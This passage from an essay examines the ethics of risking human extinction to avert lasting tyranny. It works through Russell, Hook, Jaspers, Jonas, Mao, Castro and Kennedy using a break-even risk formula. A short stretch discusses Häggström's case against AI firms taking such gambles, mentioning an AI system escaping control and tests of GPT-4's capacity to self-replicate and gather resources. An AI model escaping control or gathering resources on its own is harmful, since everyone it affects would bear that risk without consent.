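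According to Russell, Hook thought Soviet rule of the world would be "so dreadful that it would be better the human race should cease to exist". On the scale used here, that would make r negative and justify almost any risk. In the symposium, Hook (1962) described the difference between the two systems as enormous. He noted that England had given the Order of Merit to Russell, its severest critic, while the Soviet Union had humiliated the novelist Boris Pasternak. But most of his argument was about probabilities, and it would work even on a much milder view of communist rule.

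Hook was convinced that there would be no nuclear war if the West was ready to fight one. He argued that the communists believed history was on their side and that they could win without a war. They would start one only if they were sure of an easy victory, and they could not be sure because they did not trust their own people or the nations they held captive. Hook called it "criminal folly" to announce that the West would disarm alone if the Soviet Union refused controls, because this gave the Soviet government every reason to refuse.

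Surrender, however, would not reduce q to zero. China's communists, once they had nuclear weapons, were unlikely to be as patient with Moscow as the West had been, so people in the West might end up "both Red and Dead". Another contributor to *The Cold War and the West* wrote that, in practice, "better red than dead" meant accepting near-certain communist world domination in return for the probability that nuclear war would stop being a threat for a few decades, until the communist powers quarrelled. Soviet and Chinese troops did fight on their border in 1969, although a communist world with no Western enemy might have developed differently.

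Hook also denied that a nuclear war would kill everyone. He called it "the sheerest dogmatism" to predict with confidence that such a war would end all life, and wrote that much would depend on what people did beforehand. He gave no estimate of his own. His claim matters a great deal to the calculation, because p is the chance of war multiplied by the chance that the war ends humanity. If the chance of war is 20% and the chance that such a war would leave no survivors is 10%, p is only 2%.

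Finally, Hook thought that surrender would be permanent. He rejected the hope that people could disarm first and resist the occupiers later, as Europeans had resisted Hitler. Hitler had still faced countries that were free or hostile to him, he argued, and a communist dictatorship would build its own underground to destroy the resistance. Above all, a government with the only nuclear weapons in the world could threaten to destroy a town unless it handed over its resistance fighters. Everyone who had thought disarmament better than death would then have the same reason to hand them over. This is an early description of lock-in. It depends on a monopoly of nuclear weapons and the willingness to use them, not on the surveillance or artificial intelligence in more recent accounts.

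Some of Hook's opponents argued that right and wrong lose their meaning if nobody survives. Hook replied that, on this view, people on a sinking ship could behave as brutally as they liked in the rush for the lifeboats. He added that if fear of a terrible death justified surrender to the Soviet Union, those who had died fighting Hitler could ask why anyone had expected them to fight.

Hook was less fair to people who said that surrender had become more tolerable since Stalin's death. He argued that if nuclear war is the greatest of all evils, they would have surrendered to Stalin too, so Khrushchev's milder rule is irrelevant. This argument works against somebody who would not accept any risk of extinction to avoid any tyranny, which is how Compton's remark about Nazi slavery reads if we take it literally. But it fails against somebody who weighs the two dangers against each other, because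 for that person a milder tyranny has a higher r, and the risk worth taking to avoid it is smaller.

### Russell's reply

In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, Russell recalled answering that nobody knows the future, and that as long as people survive, the future may be "immensely better than the past". As an example, he wrote that the Mongol rulers Genghis Khan and his grandson Kublai Khan were only a generation apart, yet the first was horrible and the second admirable. He conceded that Hook could have found many counterexamples. In the end he relied on the claim that any chance of a better world depends on hope, which he admitted "was not a logical argument".

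The reply is stronger than he made it sound, because extinction rules out any improvement, while tyranny may not. But how much risk of extinction is worth taking to prevent a tyranny depends on how likely the tyranny is to end, so it is not enough to say that it could.

These invented figures show how the disagreement works. Suppose surrender gives the communists a 95% chance of ruling the world, and readiness to fight leaves them a 10% chance. Let q be 2%, to allow for a war between communist powers. Suppose too that a temporary tyranny is short enough, compared with the whole future, to ignore. The chances of *lasting* control are then 95% and 10%, each multiplied by the chance that communist rule never ends.

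| Chance that communist world rule would eventually end | Break-even risk if endless communist rule is worth nothing (r = 0) | Break-even risk if it is as bad as a free future is good (r = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 95% | any risk, even certainty |
| 50% | about 46% | about 95% |
| 90% | about 10% | 19% |
| 99% | about 3% | about 4% |

If communist rule is 99% likely to end, preventing it justifies at most one or two percentage points of extra extinction risk. If it is only 90% likely to end, the West could accept a total risk of 10% or more. Russell therefore had to be almost certain that communist rule would end, unless readiness to fight was very dangerous.

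He may have thought that it was. If there was a 20% chance of war and the war would certainly end humanity, then p is 20%, and surrender is better in both of the last two rows of the table. If the war had only a one-in-ten chance of leaving no survivors, p falls to 2%, which is no higher than the risk after surrender, and Hook is right in every row. Much of the quarrel was therefore about what hydrogen bombs would do, which neither philosopher was well placed to know. The calculation also favours Hook because it ignores the harm done by a nuclear war with survivors. Most people would give great weight to a war that killed half the world, even if civilisation later recovered.

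### Better dead than red

H. H. Lippincott, a retired US Navy commander and chaplain, went further than Hook. In *Nuclear Threat and Soviet Russia*, published in Christianity Today in October 1958, he attacked the position that Time had attributed to Russell. He asked whether past martyrs had been fools to die when they could have lived. Even if all consciousness was about to disappear, he wrote, it would be nobler for people to die with their morals intact than to end as "voluntary slaves". Lippincott thought that submitting to evil was wrong even if refusing meant the end of the human race, so his argument did not depend on the probability p.

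The political philosopher Hannah Arendt objected to this use of martyrdom. In the Partisan Review symposium, Arendt (1962) wrote that risking one's own life for one's country and for posterity is very different from risking the existence of the human species for the same purposes. The martyr dies partly for posterity, and extinction would leave none. She traced "better dead than red" to an ancient belief that slaves are not fully human, so that people who lose their freedom also lose their human nature. She thought nobody still believed this, least of all the liberals repeating the slogan. Her former teacher Karl Jaspers was more willing to accept the risk.

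According to Worldview's *To the Summit*, Arendt had earlier argued that a man can choose between liberty and death for himself, but not for the whole human race. This is a strong objection to treating the decision as a matter of personal honour. It doesn't settle what a government should do, however, because surrender would also be a choice for the whole human race, including everyone born under the new regime.

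Arendt was equally critical of "better red than dead". She thought that both sides showed "reckless optimism" by privately assuming the worst would not happen. Those who preferred death assumed that the losses might be smaller than people feared and that civilisation would survive, while those who preferred communism assumed that slavery would not be so bad and that freedom would not vanish for ever. This describes Hook and Russell fairly well. Hook doubted that a war would kill everyone, and Russell hoped that communist rule would become milder, as Mongol rule had between Genghis and Kublai Khan. Neither idea is foolish, but each man relied on the one that made his own choice easier.

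### Refusing the choice

The critic Irving Howe also rejected both slogans. He wrote that people might one day have to choose between nuclear war and surrender, but that it was pointless to choose in advance while other courses remained open. He wanted to contain communism, avoid war, and gain time for both camps to change. Other contributors worried that talk of courage was dangerous. One blamed frustration for making "so many Americans willing to consider nuclear war".

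George Kennan affirmed in an interview with the New York Times Magazine that it is better to be "Red than dead", according to *Civil Defense*, an article on the shelter debate. The article replied that the United States had so far shown that neither was necessary. Kennan would almost certainly have agreed, since the containment policy he proposed in the 1940s was meant to avoid both. Knowing which of two disasters someone would prefer tells us little about what they would do to avoid them both.

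Hook said much the same. He called it "patently absurd" to limit the choice to nuclear war or surrender, since the existing balance of terror was neither. He was also glad that the West had renounced preventive war. But deterrence was not safe, and in practice the argument in 1962 was about how much risk of war to run to lower the risk of communist expansion. The contributor who wrote about the near-certainty of domination said that giving priority to reducing one risk does not make the other disappear. He also thought that the arms race might already have reached the point where the West could reduce the danger of war only by accepting more danger of communist expansion.

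### The end of Soviet rule

Between 1989 and 1991, communist governments fell across Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union broke up, without a war between the great powers. These events are the best test so far of Russell's claim that tyrannies pass. Soviet rule had lasted about seventy years. Perkins notes that in his 1948 talk at Westminster School, shortly before the remarks that made it notorious, Russell called the eventual downfall of the Soviet dictatorship certain. Russell also suggested that schools and foreign travel could re-educate the whole country in about thirty years. Perkins finds this estimate "remarkably accurate", counting from Khrushchev's exchange programmes in the mid-1950s to Gorbachev. That judgement is generous, because Russell was imagining what could happen once the West had imposed itself on the world, and he expected a war that did not happen.

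But the Soviet Union never ruled the world. Before it collapsed, it had spent four decades competing with richer countries that its citizens could hear about on the radio. Hook wrote that a strong, free society beyond its borders would always be "a source of infection" to the Soviet regime. He thought the best hope was that people in the communist world would eventually win their own freedom, and that until then the West could only hold out. Events followed this forecast closely, and they fit Caplan's worry that a totalitarian world government would have no better-run neighbours to be compared with. The collapse is therefore weak evidence about the case Hook most feared, in which the West had disarmed and no strong, free society remained outside communist rule.

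The years after Stalin's death in 1953 support Russell's argument better. The terror eased under new leaders, long before the Soviet Union lost its competition with the West. As in Russell's Mongol example, the cause was a change at the top, and that could happen in a world state too, since dictators die whether or not they have rivals. But Stalin's successors governed with a powerful enemy watching them, and they kept the one-party state and the camps, though with far fewer prisoners. A communist world government that followed the same path might have become much less cruel within a generation without becoming free.

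## Jaspers and Jonas on staking humanity's existence

Hook's case for resistance depended mostly on predictions about how the Soviet government would behave. Karl Jaspers, the German philosopher who had taught Arendt, reached a similar conclusion by asking what makes a human life worth living. He had lived through the Nazi years in Germany, and according to TIME's *Books* (1961), the Nazis were about to send him and his wife to a concentration camp in 1945 when the US Army captured Heidelberg. His book *The Future of Mankind* came out in German in 1958 and in English in 1961. About twenty years after the German edition, the German philosopher Hans Jonas argued that nobody may ever stake humanity's existence, for freedom or for anything else.

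### Two dangers

Jaspers first discussed the bomb at length in a 1956 radio lecture. He told his listeners that humanity could now destroy itself and most likely would, as Andrén recounts in *Karl Jaspers on the Atomic Bomb and Responsibility* (2019). Even if people avoided a nuclear war, the danger would never go away, because they would still know how to make the weapons.

In the book, Jaspers compared two dangers, the bomb and totalitarian or "total" rule. TIME quotes his comparison: "By one, we lose life; by the other, a life that is worth living."

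Jaspers used "total rule" to mean something worse than ordinary dictatorship. Bousquet (2024), in *Nuclear existentialism*, notes that he drew on Arendt's analysis of the Nazi and Soviet regimes. Arendt argued that older tyrannies crushed political opposition but left much of private life alone, whereas a total regime tries to control everything and keeps up its terror and its camps even after defeating its opponents. Jaspers thought such a regime negated the human capacity for freedom, and that people under it, though still alive, could not live a truly human life.

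Since the end of the war, Jaspers had worried about how long total rule might last. In *The Question of German Guilt*, written just after foreign armies had freed Germany from Hitler, he imagined a dictatorship taking over the English-speaking countries from within. After that, he wrote, "there would no longer be an outside, nor a liberation" (quoted in Printculture's *Spoken in 1945*). Caplan raised the same worry about a totalitarian world government sixty years later. Jaspers added that man cannot be enslaved for ever, but found this a very distant comfort.

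### The case for staking everything

Jaspers did not think survival was the highest good. He called readiness for sacrifice "the foundation of true humanity", because people who are willing to die for something show that they are free. If totalitarian rule destroys freedom, it destroys what makes survival valuable. He concluded that life, "individual life as well as all life", can be staked for the sake of a life worth living. He therefore refused to consider surrender as a way of getting rid of the bomb.

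According to Bousquet, Jaspers gave the two dangers equal weight. That puts r at about 0 on the scale used here, and at that value the simple formula allows any risk of extinction short of certainty.

Jaspers would probably have disliked this way of putting it. He distinguished reason, in which a person is fully involved, from the "mere intellect" of strategists who calculate from a distance. He gave no maximum acceptable risk and claimed only that all life *can* be staked.

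Jaspers also limited the claim by denying that either disaster was certain. According to TIME's review, he thought that using one atomic bomb need not lead to using them all, or to everyone's death, and that if fear of the bomb led humanity into totalitarian slavery, people might eventually recover their freedom. Hook likewise expected survivors of a nuclear war, which makes resistance less dangerous. Russell likewise hoped for recovery from totalitarian rule, which lowers the risk worth taking to prevent it. As in their dispute, a 90% chance that total rule would end fairly soon still leaves a break-even risk of about 10%, though that is far short of "any risk".

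Jaspers did not want a war either. He thought that deterrence could only postpone a nuclear war, and that people would have to abolish war altogether. He hoped that states would give up part of their sovereignty through treaties and shared institutions. Unlike Russell, he rejected world government, which he thought could come only through conquest and last only through despotism. He also thought unilateral disarmament was a delusion, and pointed to Hungary in 1956 to show how the Soviet Union would have treated Gandhi. He thought treaties would not be enough unless individuals also changed morally, and he hoped that a "creative fear" of the bomb would make them do so.

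Jaspers's remark that man either grows in freedom or "forfeits his right to live" is much harder to defend. He may have meant it as a warning to humanity as a whole, but the people with the least freedom under total rule are its victims, and a prisoner in a Soviet camp had not forfeited his right to live.

### Morgenthau and Anders

Hans Morgenthau, a leading American scholar of international relations, supported the development of the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. In a 1961 review, he called *The Future of Mankind* "a work of major importance". But his essay *Death in the Nuclear Age*, published a few months later, undermines Jaspers's view of sacrifice. Morgenthau argued that people without religious faith have two main consolations for death. They can die for a cause they have chosen, or hope that others will remember them and carry on their work. A nuclear war would remove both, because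 the person who chose to die would die alongside millions who had not, and nobody would be left to remember them or benefit from their sacrifice.

This develops Arendt's point that a martyr dies partly for posterity. It is a good reply to anyone who gives extinction some positive value because they think humanity's death in the cause of freedom would be noble. But Jaspers doesn't need that idea. If the gamble succeeds, there will be a free posterity. He could accept that extinction would be a meaningless loss and still think total rule just as bad.

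*Apokalypse für Anfänger* (Pollmann 2018) describes how Günther Anders, a philosopher and anti-nuclear campaigner, accused Jaspers of a "two-hells axiom", meaning that Jaspers had reduced the nuclear question to a choice between atomic destruction and Soviet totalitarianism. Anders called the threat of annihilation itself "totalitarian", and described the bomb as blackmail that had become an object. He also opposed Soviet weapons, and rejected the belief of many on the left that nuclear technology served more humane purposes on the socialist side of the Iron Curtain.

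If Anders was right, keeping the bomb to defend freedom brings some of the second danger into the free world, because everyone then lives under a threat they cannot escape. He was partly right, but he exaggerated. He could publish attacks on nuclear weapons in West Germany, whereas a Soviet citizen who attacked Soviet weapons in the same way would have risked prison. His complaint about the two hells is fairer, since the alternatives in 1958 included various kinds of deterrence, negotiation and arms control. But Jaspers discussed some of these himself and denied that either hell was inevitable.

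Anders also argued that the bomb cannot be a means to anything, because a means should be in proportion to its end and a nuclear war could destroy everyone who had any ends. This is a strong argument against fighting such a war for freedom, but a weaker one against a threat meant to prevent it. Jaspers himself, however, expected the threat to fail eventually.

Anders's letters to Arendt suggest that the disagreement went deeper. Grelz (2025), in *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?*, quotes him calling his own arguments "starkly anti-Jasperian" and complaining that Arendt had taken a "highly positive stance" on Jaspers's book. This is a little surprising, because Arendt had argued that a man may choose death over slavery for himself but not for the human race. Grelz thinks Anders never fully explained his hostility, and suspects it came from his general objection to existentialism, which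 he thought too concerned with the individual's inner life.

### When Jonas would allow a gamble

Jonas met Anders at a seminar in Freiburg in the 1920s, and they stayed friends for life. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German original 1979), Jonas was less concerned with communism than with the dangers of modern technology, including nuclear weapons, environmental damage and genetic engineering. He had observed in the essay *Technology and Responsibility* that earlier moral thinkers took the human condition as fixed and the reach of human action as narrow, and that technology had made both assumptions false. He proposed a new rule, that people should act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life".

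His argument about gambling with that permanence begins with everyday actions. Every action is partly a wager, because nobody knows all its consequences, and other people nearly always have something at stake. A driver, for example, puts pedestrians at some risk. A rule against ever staking what belongs to others would forbid almost everything, so Jonas asked only that people not do it carelessly or for trivial reasons.

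Jonas was stricter about staking everything that others have, above all their lives. He thought nobody may do that for personal advantage, but a political leader may stake the existence of a whole nation to save it from destruction or enslavement. The leader acts on the nation's behalf and can presume that its people would agree.

For Jonas, a leader may stake the nation's existence only to prevent a supreme evil, not to give the nation a magnificent future, because people can live without the supreme good but not with the supreme evil. He used this asymmetry to argue against technological optimists, who want to improve a life that is already tolerable.

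The break-even formula has no such asymmetry. In the first section's invented case, the rival's future was worth four-fifths as much as one's own, and the formula allowed a 24% risk of extinction to avoid losing the other fifth. Jonas would surely have rejected that risk, because such a future is disappointing but hardly a supreme evil. On his principle, it would not justify staking even a single nation.

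Jaspers wanted to avert a supreme evil, so up to this point Jonas seems to be on his side. But Jonas allowed a leader to risk only a nation, not humanity. He argued that a leader can presume citizens would agree to fight for their freedom, but nobody can presume that future humanity would agree to its own non-existence. Even if it did agree, that would not be enough, because humanity has an unconditional duty to exist. An individual may perhaps have a right to suicide, but humanity has none. Jonas thought the stake was so large that even a possibility of losing it should rule out the gamble, whatever the gamble was meant to prevent or achieve.

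The duty to exist is the most disputable part of Jonas's argument. He based his ethics on metaphysics rather than religion, and a reader who rejects the metaphysics will need another reason to treat extinction as uniquely forbidden. The point about consent does not depend on the metaphysics.

A ban on any possibility of extinction is also impossible to obey. The mathematician Olle Häggström points out that crossing a street carries some tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo did in 1914. So in practice "never" has to mean something like "never above a negligible level", and somebody has to choose that level. Compton's supposed limit of three in a million was one attempt.

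### Existence and essence

Jonas held that people must never gamble with either the existence or the essence of humanity. Jaspers could object that if totalitarian rule destroys what makes people human, then surrendering to it gambles with that essence, so Jonas's principle forbids surrender too.

The rule can be read this way. transnational.live's *The Imperative of Responsibility* (2023) takes "genuine human life" to include the autonomy, dignity and integrity of future people, all of which a totalitarian regime would attack. Grelz notes that Jonas, Jaspers and Anders feared the loss of people's humanity as well as their physical death.

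But if resisting stakes humanity's existence and surrendering stakes its essence, Jonas's rule forbids both and gives no reason to prefer either. Jaspers still needs a reason to risk existence for the sake of essence, and there is a simple reason to do the opposite. The essence of man cannot survive if no people do, so extinction destroys both. A tyranny that leaves people alive may also leave them with the capacity for freedom, which they can pass on to their children. Jaspers himself implies this when he remarks that man cannot be enslaved for ever.

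Jonas did not think that every dictatorship would end genuine human life. He considered whether an authoritarian government might be better than a democracy at imposing the restraint that modern technology requires. An appeal to the essence of man would better support Jaspers's argument if a regime could change its subjects so thoroughly, for example by genetic engineering, that they could no longer want or use freedom. The loss might then be as complete as extinction, but the Soviet Union of 1958 could not change people in this way.

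### People who never agreed

Jaspers began with a person who gives up his own life, then applied the same reasoning to "all life". But a government that stakes humanity's existence also stakes the lives of citizens who opposed the policy, people in neutral countries, children everywhere, and the rival's own subjects, whom the government may claim to be defending. Bousquet contrasts Jaspers with the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who based ethics on responsibility for the deaths of other people, friends or enemies, rather than on how a person faces his own. On this view, being willing to die for freedom does not entitle anyone to risk other people's lives.

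Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, makes a similar argument about the companies building AI. He imagines a family in a taxi that reaches a drawbridge as it begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would obviously refuse. Häggström compares this with the decision facing Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to release a new model, GPT-5. Nobody could reliably estimate the chance that such a model would cause a catastrophe, and about eight billion lives were at stake. Unlike the taxi driver, Altman had asked hardly anyone whether to take the risk.

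A defender of the gamble would say that this story leaves out the rival. Suppose kidnappers are chasing the taxi and will hold the family captive for life if it stops. The family might then want the driver to jump, and there may be no time to ask. If he stops, he also decides their future without their agreement. In the same way, a government that surrenders imposes the rival's rule on everyone who would have preferred to resist, including people not yet born.

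This reply works against giving everyone a veto. Some people would veto the gamble and others would veto surrender, which would leave the government with no permissible choice. Häggström sees a similar problem with applying informed consent, a principle from medicine, to large technical projects. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that informed consent requires at least a right to opt out. But if everyone had that right, almost no project that affects many people could go ahead.

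The reply shows only that both choices impose something, and there are at least three reasons to think the two impositions are not equally easy to justify.

One is the difference between causing a harm and failing to prevent it. If the driver stops, the kidnappers wrong the family, but if he jumps and misses, he has killed them himself. Many people think that killing needs a much stronger justification. The distinction blurs in a nuclear war, where the enemy might fire first or fire most of the weapons. It is much clearer when a government's own scientists build the thing that kills everyone. That would have happened if the Trinity test had ignited the atmosphere, and it would happen if an AI system built in a hurry escaped control.

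Russell also argued that a tyranny may end, while nobody can undo extinction. This argument matters less if the rival's control is permanent.

Finally, the gamble is better for some of the people it affects than for others. Suppose that people judge it only by their own prospects, that the rival is certain to win without it, that it is sure to stop the rival, and that there is no other risk of extinction. If citizens of a free country think life under the rival would be worth half as much as their present life, they might accept a risk of up to 50%. People in a neutral country who already live under a dictator, and expect to go on doing so, might think the rival would make their lives only 5% worse, so they would accept a risk of no more than 5%. A free government that took a 20% risk would stay within its own citizens' limit but expose the others to four times the risk they would accept,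 even though they have just as much to lose from extinction.

The unborn are a harder case for the argument from consent. If the gamble fails, they will never exist to complain, but if the government surrenders, they may complain about being born under a tyranny. Consent alone therefore gives the strange result that extinction seems to wrong future people less than oppression does. Jonas could answer this because he thought the duty to preserve humanity was a duty to make sure that there would be people at all, rather than a duty owed to particular future individuals.

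We can also ask what future people would choose. Even under the harshest governments, most people have wanted to go on living, and many have chosen to have children. This is some evidence that they found their lives worth living, though it doesn't prove they would have refused every gamble for freedom. Jaspers might have replied that they had grown used to a life that was not worth living, but he would then have been judging their lives for them.

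### Consent by vote

Because individual consent is impractical, Häggström wants companies to have democratically legitimate consent from the population at large, given in elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. No such election had been held when he wrote, and he thought polls in Western countries showed a majority in favour of slowing down. Jaspers wanted something similar, since he believed responsible leadership was possible only in a society of responsible individuals. The Manhattan Project was much further from this standard, if Compton really decided on an acceptable risk without telling any elected official.

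Citizens who lost a vote would have less reason to complain than if the decision had been made in secret, because they would have had a chance to persuade the others. But a vote would not answer foreigners' complaints. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and an American majority cannot consent on behalf of people in India or Brazil, let alone the people living under the rival. Treaties could bring in more governments, but some of them would not represent their own people.

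People would also need to know what they were voting for. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that everyone has a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept from continued AI development, and put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure separately to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases, so agreeing to one release is very different from agreeing to the whole series. He thinks developers should have to show in advance that the risk is small, and he puts the actual risk well into double-digit percentages, though he admits others may dispute this.

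Häggström also sees an uncomfortable likeness between LA-602, which closes with a call for further work, and OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. That report called for further research after finding that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources. But the physicists had a much stronger theoretical case than OpenAI did that the danger was negligible.

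Häggström discusses the rival only briefly. He says that people who answer calls for restraint with "but China" tend to forget that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be keener than American ones to destroy the world. That is a good reason to think China might agree to a joint halt, which would be better than gambling or surrendering. It would not reassure someone who expects China to build superintelligence safely and then use it to rule the world forever. In Häggström's taxi story, the passengers stand to lose only five minutes by waiting, and nothing corresponds to Jaspers's second danger.

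## Mao, Castro and Kennedy: the same reasoning on opposing sides

Compton, Russell, Hook and Jaspers all asked how much danger the West should accept to keep a totalitarian power from ruling the world. Communist leaders faced the same question, but with imperialism as the evil. At least two of them, Mao Zedong and Fidel Castro, suggested that their cause might justify nuclear war.

### Mao in Moscow, 1957

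Sixty-eight communist and workers' parties met in Moscow in November 1957, forty years after the Russian Revolution. The Soviet Union had just launched the first two artificial satellites, and Mao, the leader of communist China, thought the balance of power had shifted for good. According to the *Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech* (1957), he gave ten reasons, including the satellites, the Korean War and the retreat of the European empires.

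In the same speech he considered the worst case, a war with atomic and hydrogen bombs. He said it might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, and he thought even this estimate too low, but "it would not be that bad even if it were a half". He had argued this with Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, telling him that half of humanity would remain, imperialism would be gone and the whole world would be socialist. The population, he said, would grow back within fifty or a hundred years.

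Mao was talking about 1.35 billion deaths, not extinction. He assumed that some people would survive, and he did not say what he would think of a war that killed everyone. He also did not explain why Nehru, who was more pessimistic, was wrong, or why the survivors would all be socialists when the two camps would have bombed each other.

The break-even formula gives Mao's position surprising support. If humanity has a million-year future, losing half the population for a century removes at most 0.005% of it. By the formula, such a war would therefore be justified if nothing else could prevent a permanent regime even 0.01% worse than socialism. Anyone who defends a gamble by the length of the future, without separately counting the people it would kill, must either accept this conclusion or explain why it is wrong.

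On Mao's premises, however, a war would have gained very little. He compared imperialism to the sun at five in the afternoon and socialism to the sun at six or seven in the morning. He wanted fifteen years of peace, in which he expected the Soviet Union to overtake America and China to overtake Britain. If socialism was going to win anyway, the chance of lasting capitalist control was close to zero, and there was no reason to fight. Hook attributed this reasoning to the communists when he predicted that they would not start a war.

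Mao may instead have been trying to deter an attack. China had no atomic bomb in 1957, only grenades, as he put it, so its government had good reason to sound unafraid. He spoke of a war that the imperialists would "impose", and he hoped that after fifteen years of peace "no one will dare to fight against us". A threat only works if its target hears it, though, and Mao was speaking to fellow communists, in a speech the Chinese authorities did not publish in full until 1985. But he can hardly have expected sixty-eight parties to keep a secret, and he had already said much the same to Nehru. Since the words would be useful as a threat whether or not he meant them, we can't infer from them what he would have done in a war.

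Mao did tone down at least some of the speech afterwards. He had told the delegates that a single Soviet telegram stopped the Suez war of 1956, but in the Chinese text he edited (1957), the Soviet warning only helped to stop it.

The Chinese party signed the conference's peace manifesto after some hesitation, but its disagreement with Moscow about war soon became public. *The Documents of the Great Debate* (2005), a collection of Chinese and Soviet texts, includes "On the Question of War and Peace", a speech the Chinese delegate Liu Chang-sheng gave to an international trade union meeting in June 1960. Mao had also called the world's reactionaries "paper tigers", though a summary of his Moscow remarks (1957) adds that he urged his listeners to take them seriously. Five years later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made the opposite point when he told the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný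 that imperialism "is no paper tiger". The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) quotes this from the minutes of their meeting on 30 October 1962, two days after the world had come close to the war that Mao had described.

### Castro's letter and Khrushchev's answer

In 1961 the United States backed a failed invasion of Cuba by Cuban exiles. The following year the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to the island. On 22 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy revealed that American aircraft had found the launch sites and announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine.

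In his letter to Khrushchev of 26 October, Castro wrote that he expected the Americans to attack within one to three days, more likely with air strikes than an invasion. But if they did invade to occupy Cuba, he wrote, the Soviet Union must never let them strike first with nuclear weapons. It should then end the danger for good, which he called an act of "the most legitimate self-defense". He added, "However harsh and terrible the solution, there would be no other."

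Readers of this letter have disagreed about what Castro was asking for. The Wilson Center's archive summarises it as a suggestion of a retaliatory strike, while Khrushchev described it to Castro as a proposal to be "the first to carry out a nuclear strike". Each description is partly right. Castro wanted the Soviet Union to act only after an invasion of Cuba, but if that invasion were conventional, the Soviet Union would still have been the first to use nuclear weapons against the other superpower's territory.

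Castro's reasoning resembles Russell's in the 1940s, when Russell argued that a war soon would be better than a worse one later. Castro thought an invasion would prove that the Americans were aggressive enough to launch a nuclear attack, so waiting would only let them strike first. He wrote nothing about how many people would die, and he may not have considered extinction.

Khrushchev told Novotný that he and his colleagues had been "completely aghast". He explained why to Castro in a letter of 30 October, printed in full in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, a collection of their letters (1962). He argued that the strike would have started a world war in which millions would have died and Cuba would have burned first, and that the survivors would have blamed their leaders for not preventing it. Castro had written proudly of the Cuban people's readiness to resist. Khrushchev agreed that they would have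 fought bravely, but said they would have perished. "We struggle against imperialism, not in order to die," he wrote, but to lose as little as possible and win more later.

In the same letter, Khrushchev said that the struggle would go on until one of the two systems triumphed worldwide, and that "we know that it will be our communist system". He and Castro broadly agreed about which side deserved to win, but he rejected the gamble that Castro proposed. Khrushchev thought that his side could win later without a nuclear war, and he had found a safer way to protect Cuba, which was to withdraw the missiles in exchange for Kennedy's promise not to invade.

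In notes he made before dictating the letter (1962), Khrushchev compared Castro to a peasant in a poem he had learned as a child. The peasant's hired hand saves him from a bear by killing it with an axe, and the peasant scolds him for ruining the bearskin. But Khrushchev had made the deal without asking Castro, who recalled at a conference thirty years later Cuba's indignation at having become "some type of game token". The British ambassador in Havana, Herbert Marchant, wrote at the time that it was "better to be humiliated than to be wiped out". This resembles "better red than dead", except that here the communists have to accept the humiliation.

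### What Kennedy was trying to prevent

Kennedy also said he was ready to risk nuclear war. In his *Radio and Television Report to the American People* (1962), broadcast on 22 October, he said the United States would not take that risk too early or without need, but would not shrink from it when it had to be faced. He admitted that in such a war "even the fruits of victory would be ashes in our mouth", but said the greatest danger was to do nothing. His goal, as quoted in the Kennedy Library's record of the *Address During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), was both peace and freedom, "not peace at the expense of freedom".

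Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, later reported that Kennedy had put the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even". This is the best-known estimate, but other participants gave much lower ones. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) quotes McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, who put the risk at one in 100, and Douglas Dillon, another of Kennedy's advisers, who remembered no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor who has studied the risk of nuclear war, warns that participants sometimes had reasons to exaggerate the danger or to play it down. He estimates that a crisis like this one has a more than 10% chance of ending in full-scale nuclear war.

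None of them knew all the facts at the time. American destroyers attacked three Soviet submarines without knowing that each carried a nuclear torpedo. Graham Allison writes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* that there were also about 100 smaller nuclear weapons in Cuba, which the local Soviet commander could have fired without codes or orders from Moscow. An American invasion, planned for the third week of the confrontation, would probably have met a nuclear response. Castro also wanted the Soviet Union to strike if the Americans invaded. Allison thinks the resulting war might have killed 100 million Americans and more than 100 million Russians.

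Kennedy was not facing Soviet rule of the world. His stated objective was to prevent the use of the missiles in Cuba and get them out of the Western Hemisphere, though he also called on Khrushchev to abandon a "course of world domination". His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued at the advisers' first meeting that the missiles did not significantly change the strategic balance, because the Soviet Union could already hit the United States from its own territory. The Soviet Union had itself put up with American missiles in Turkey without falling under American control.

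Suppose, generously to Kennedy, that leaving the missiles in Cuba would have raised the chance of lasting Soviet world rule from 5% to 6%, and that such rule would be as bad as extinction. Removing them would then justify an extinction risk of about 1%. If the chance of war was between one in three and one in two, and one such war in ten would leave no survivors, the extinction risk was between 3% and 5%, far above that limit. If only one such war in a hundred would leave no survivors, the risk was at most 0.5%, and the formula would justify the blockade. But it would do so only because it ignores everyone killed in a war that humanity survives. Even if the chance of war was one in three, Allison's figure of 200 million deaths gives an expected toll of about 67 million, comparable to that of the Second World War.

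Kennedy's best answer was that holding back was dangerous too. He said the 1930s had taught that "aggressive conduct, if allowed to go unchecked, ultimately leads to war". If the Soviet Union would have followed the missiles with a bolder move, perhaps against West Berlin, accepting them might only have postponed the crisis. That is possible, but it doesn't show that he had to begin with a public confrontation. The Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* notes that Kennedy implied secret diplomacy would not have been enough. Secret diplomacy was nevertheless part of the solution. Hours before Khrushchev announced the withdrawal, Kennedy's brother Robert and the Soviet ambassador privately agreed to exchange the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba. A defender of the blockade can reply that Khrushchev would not have accepted this deal without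 the pressure, and we can't know whether he would have.

### If both sides may say it

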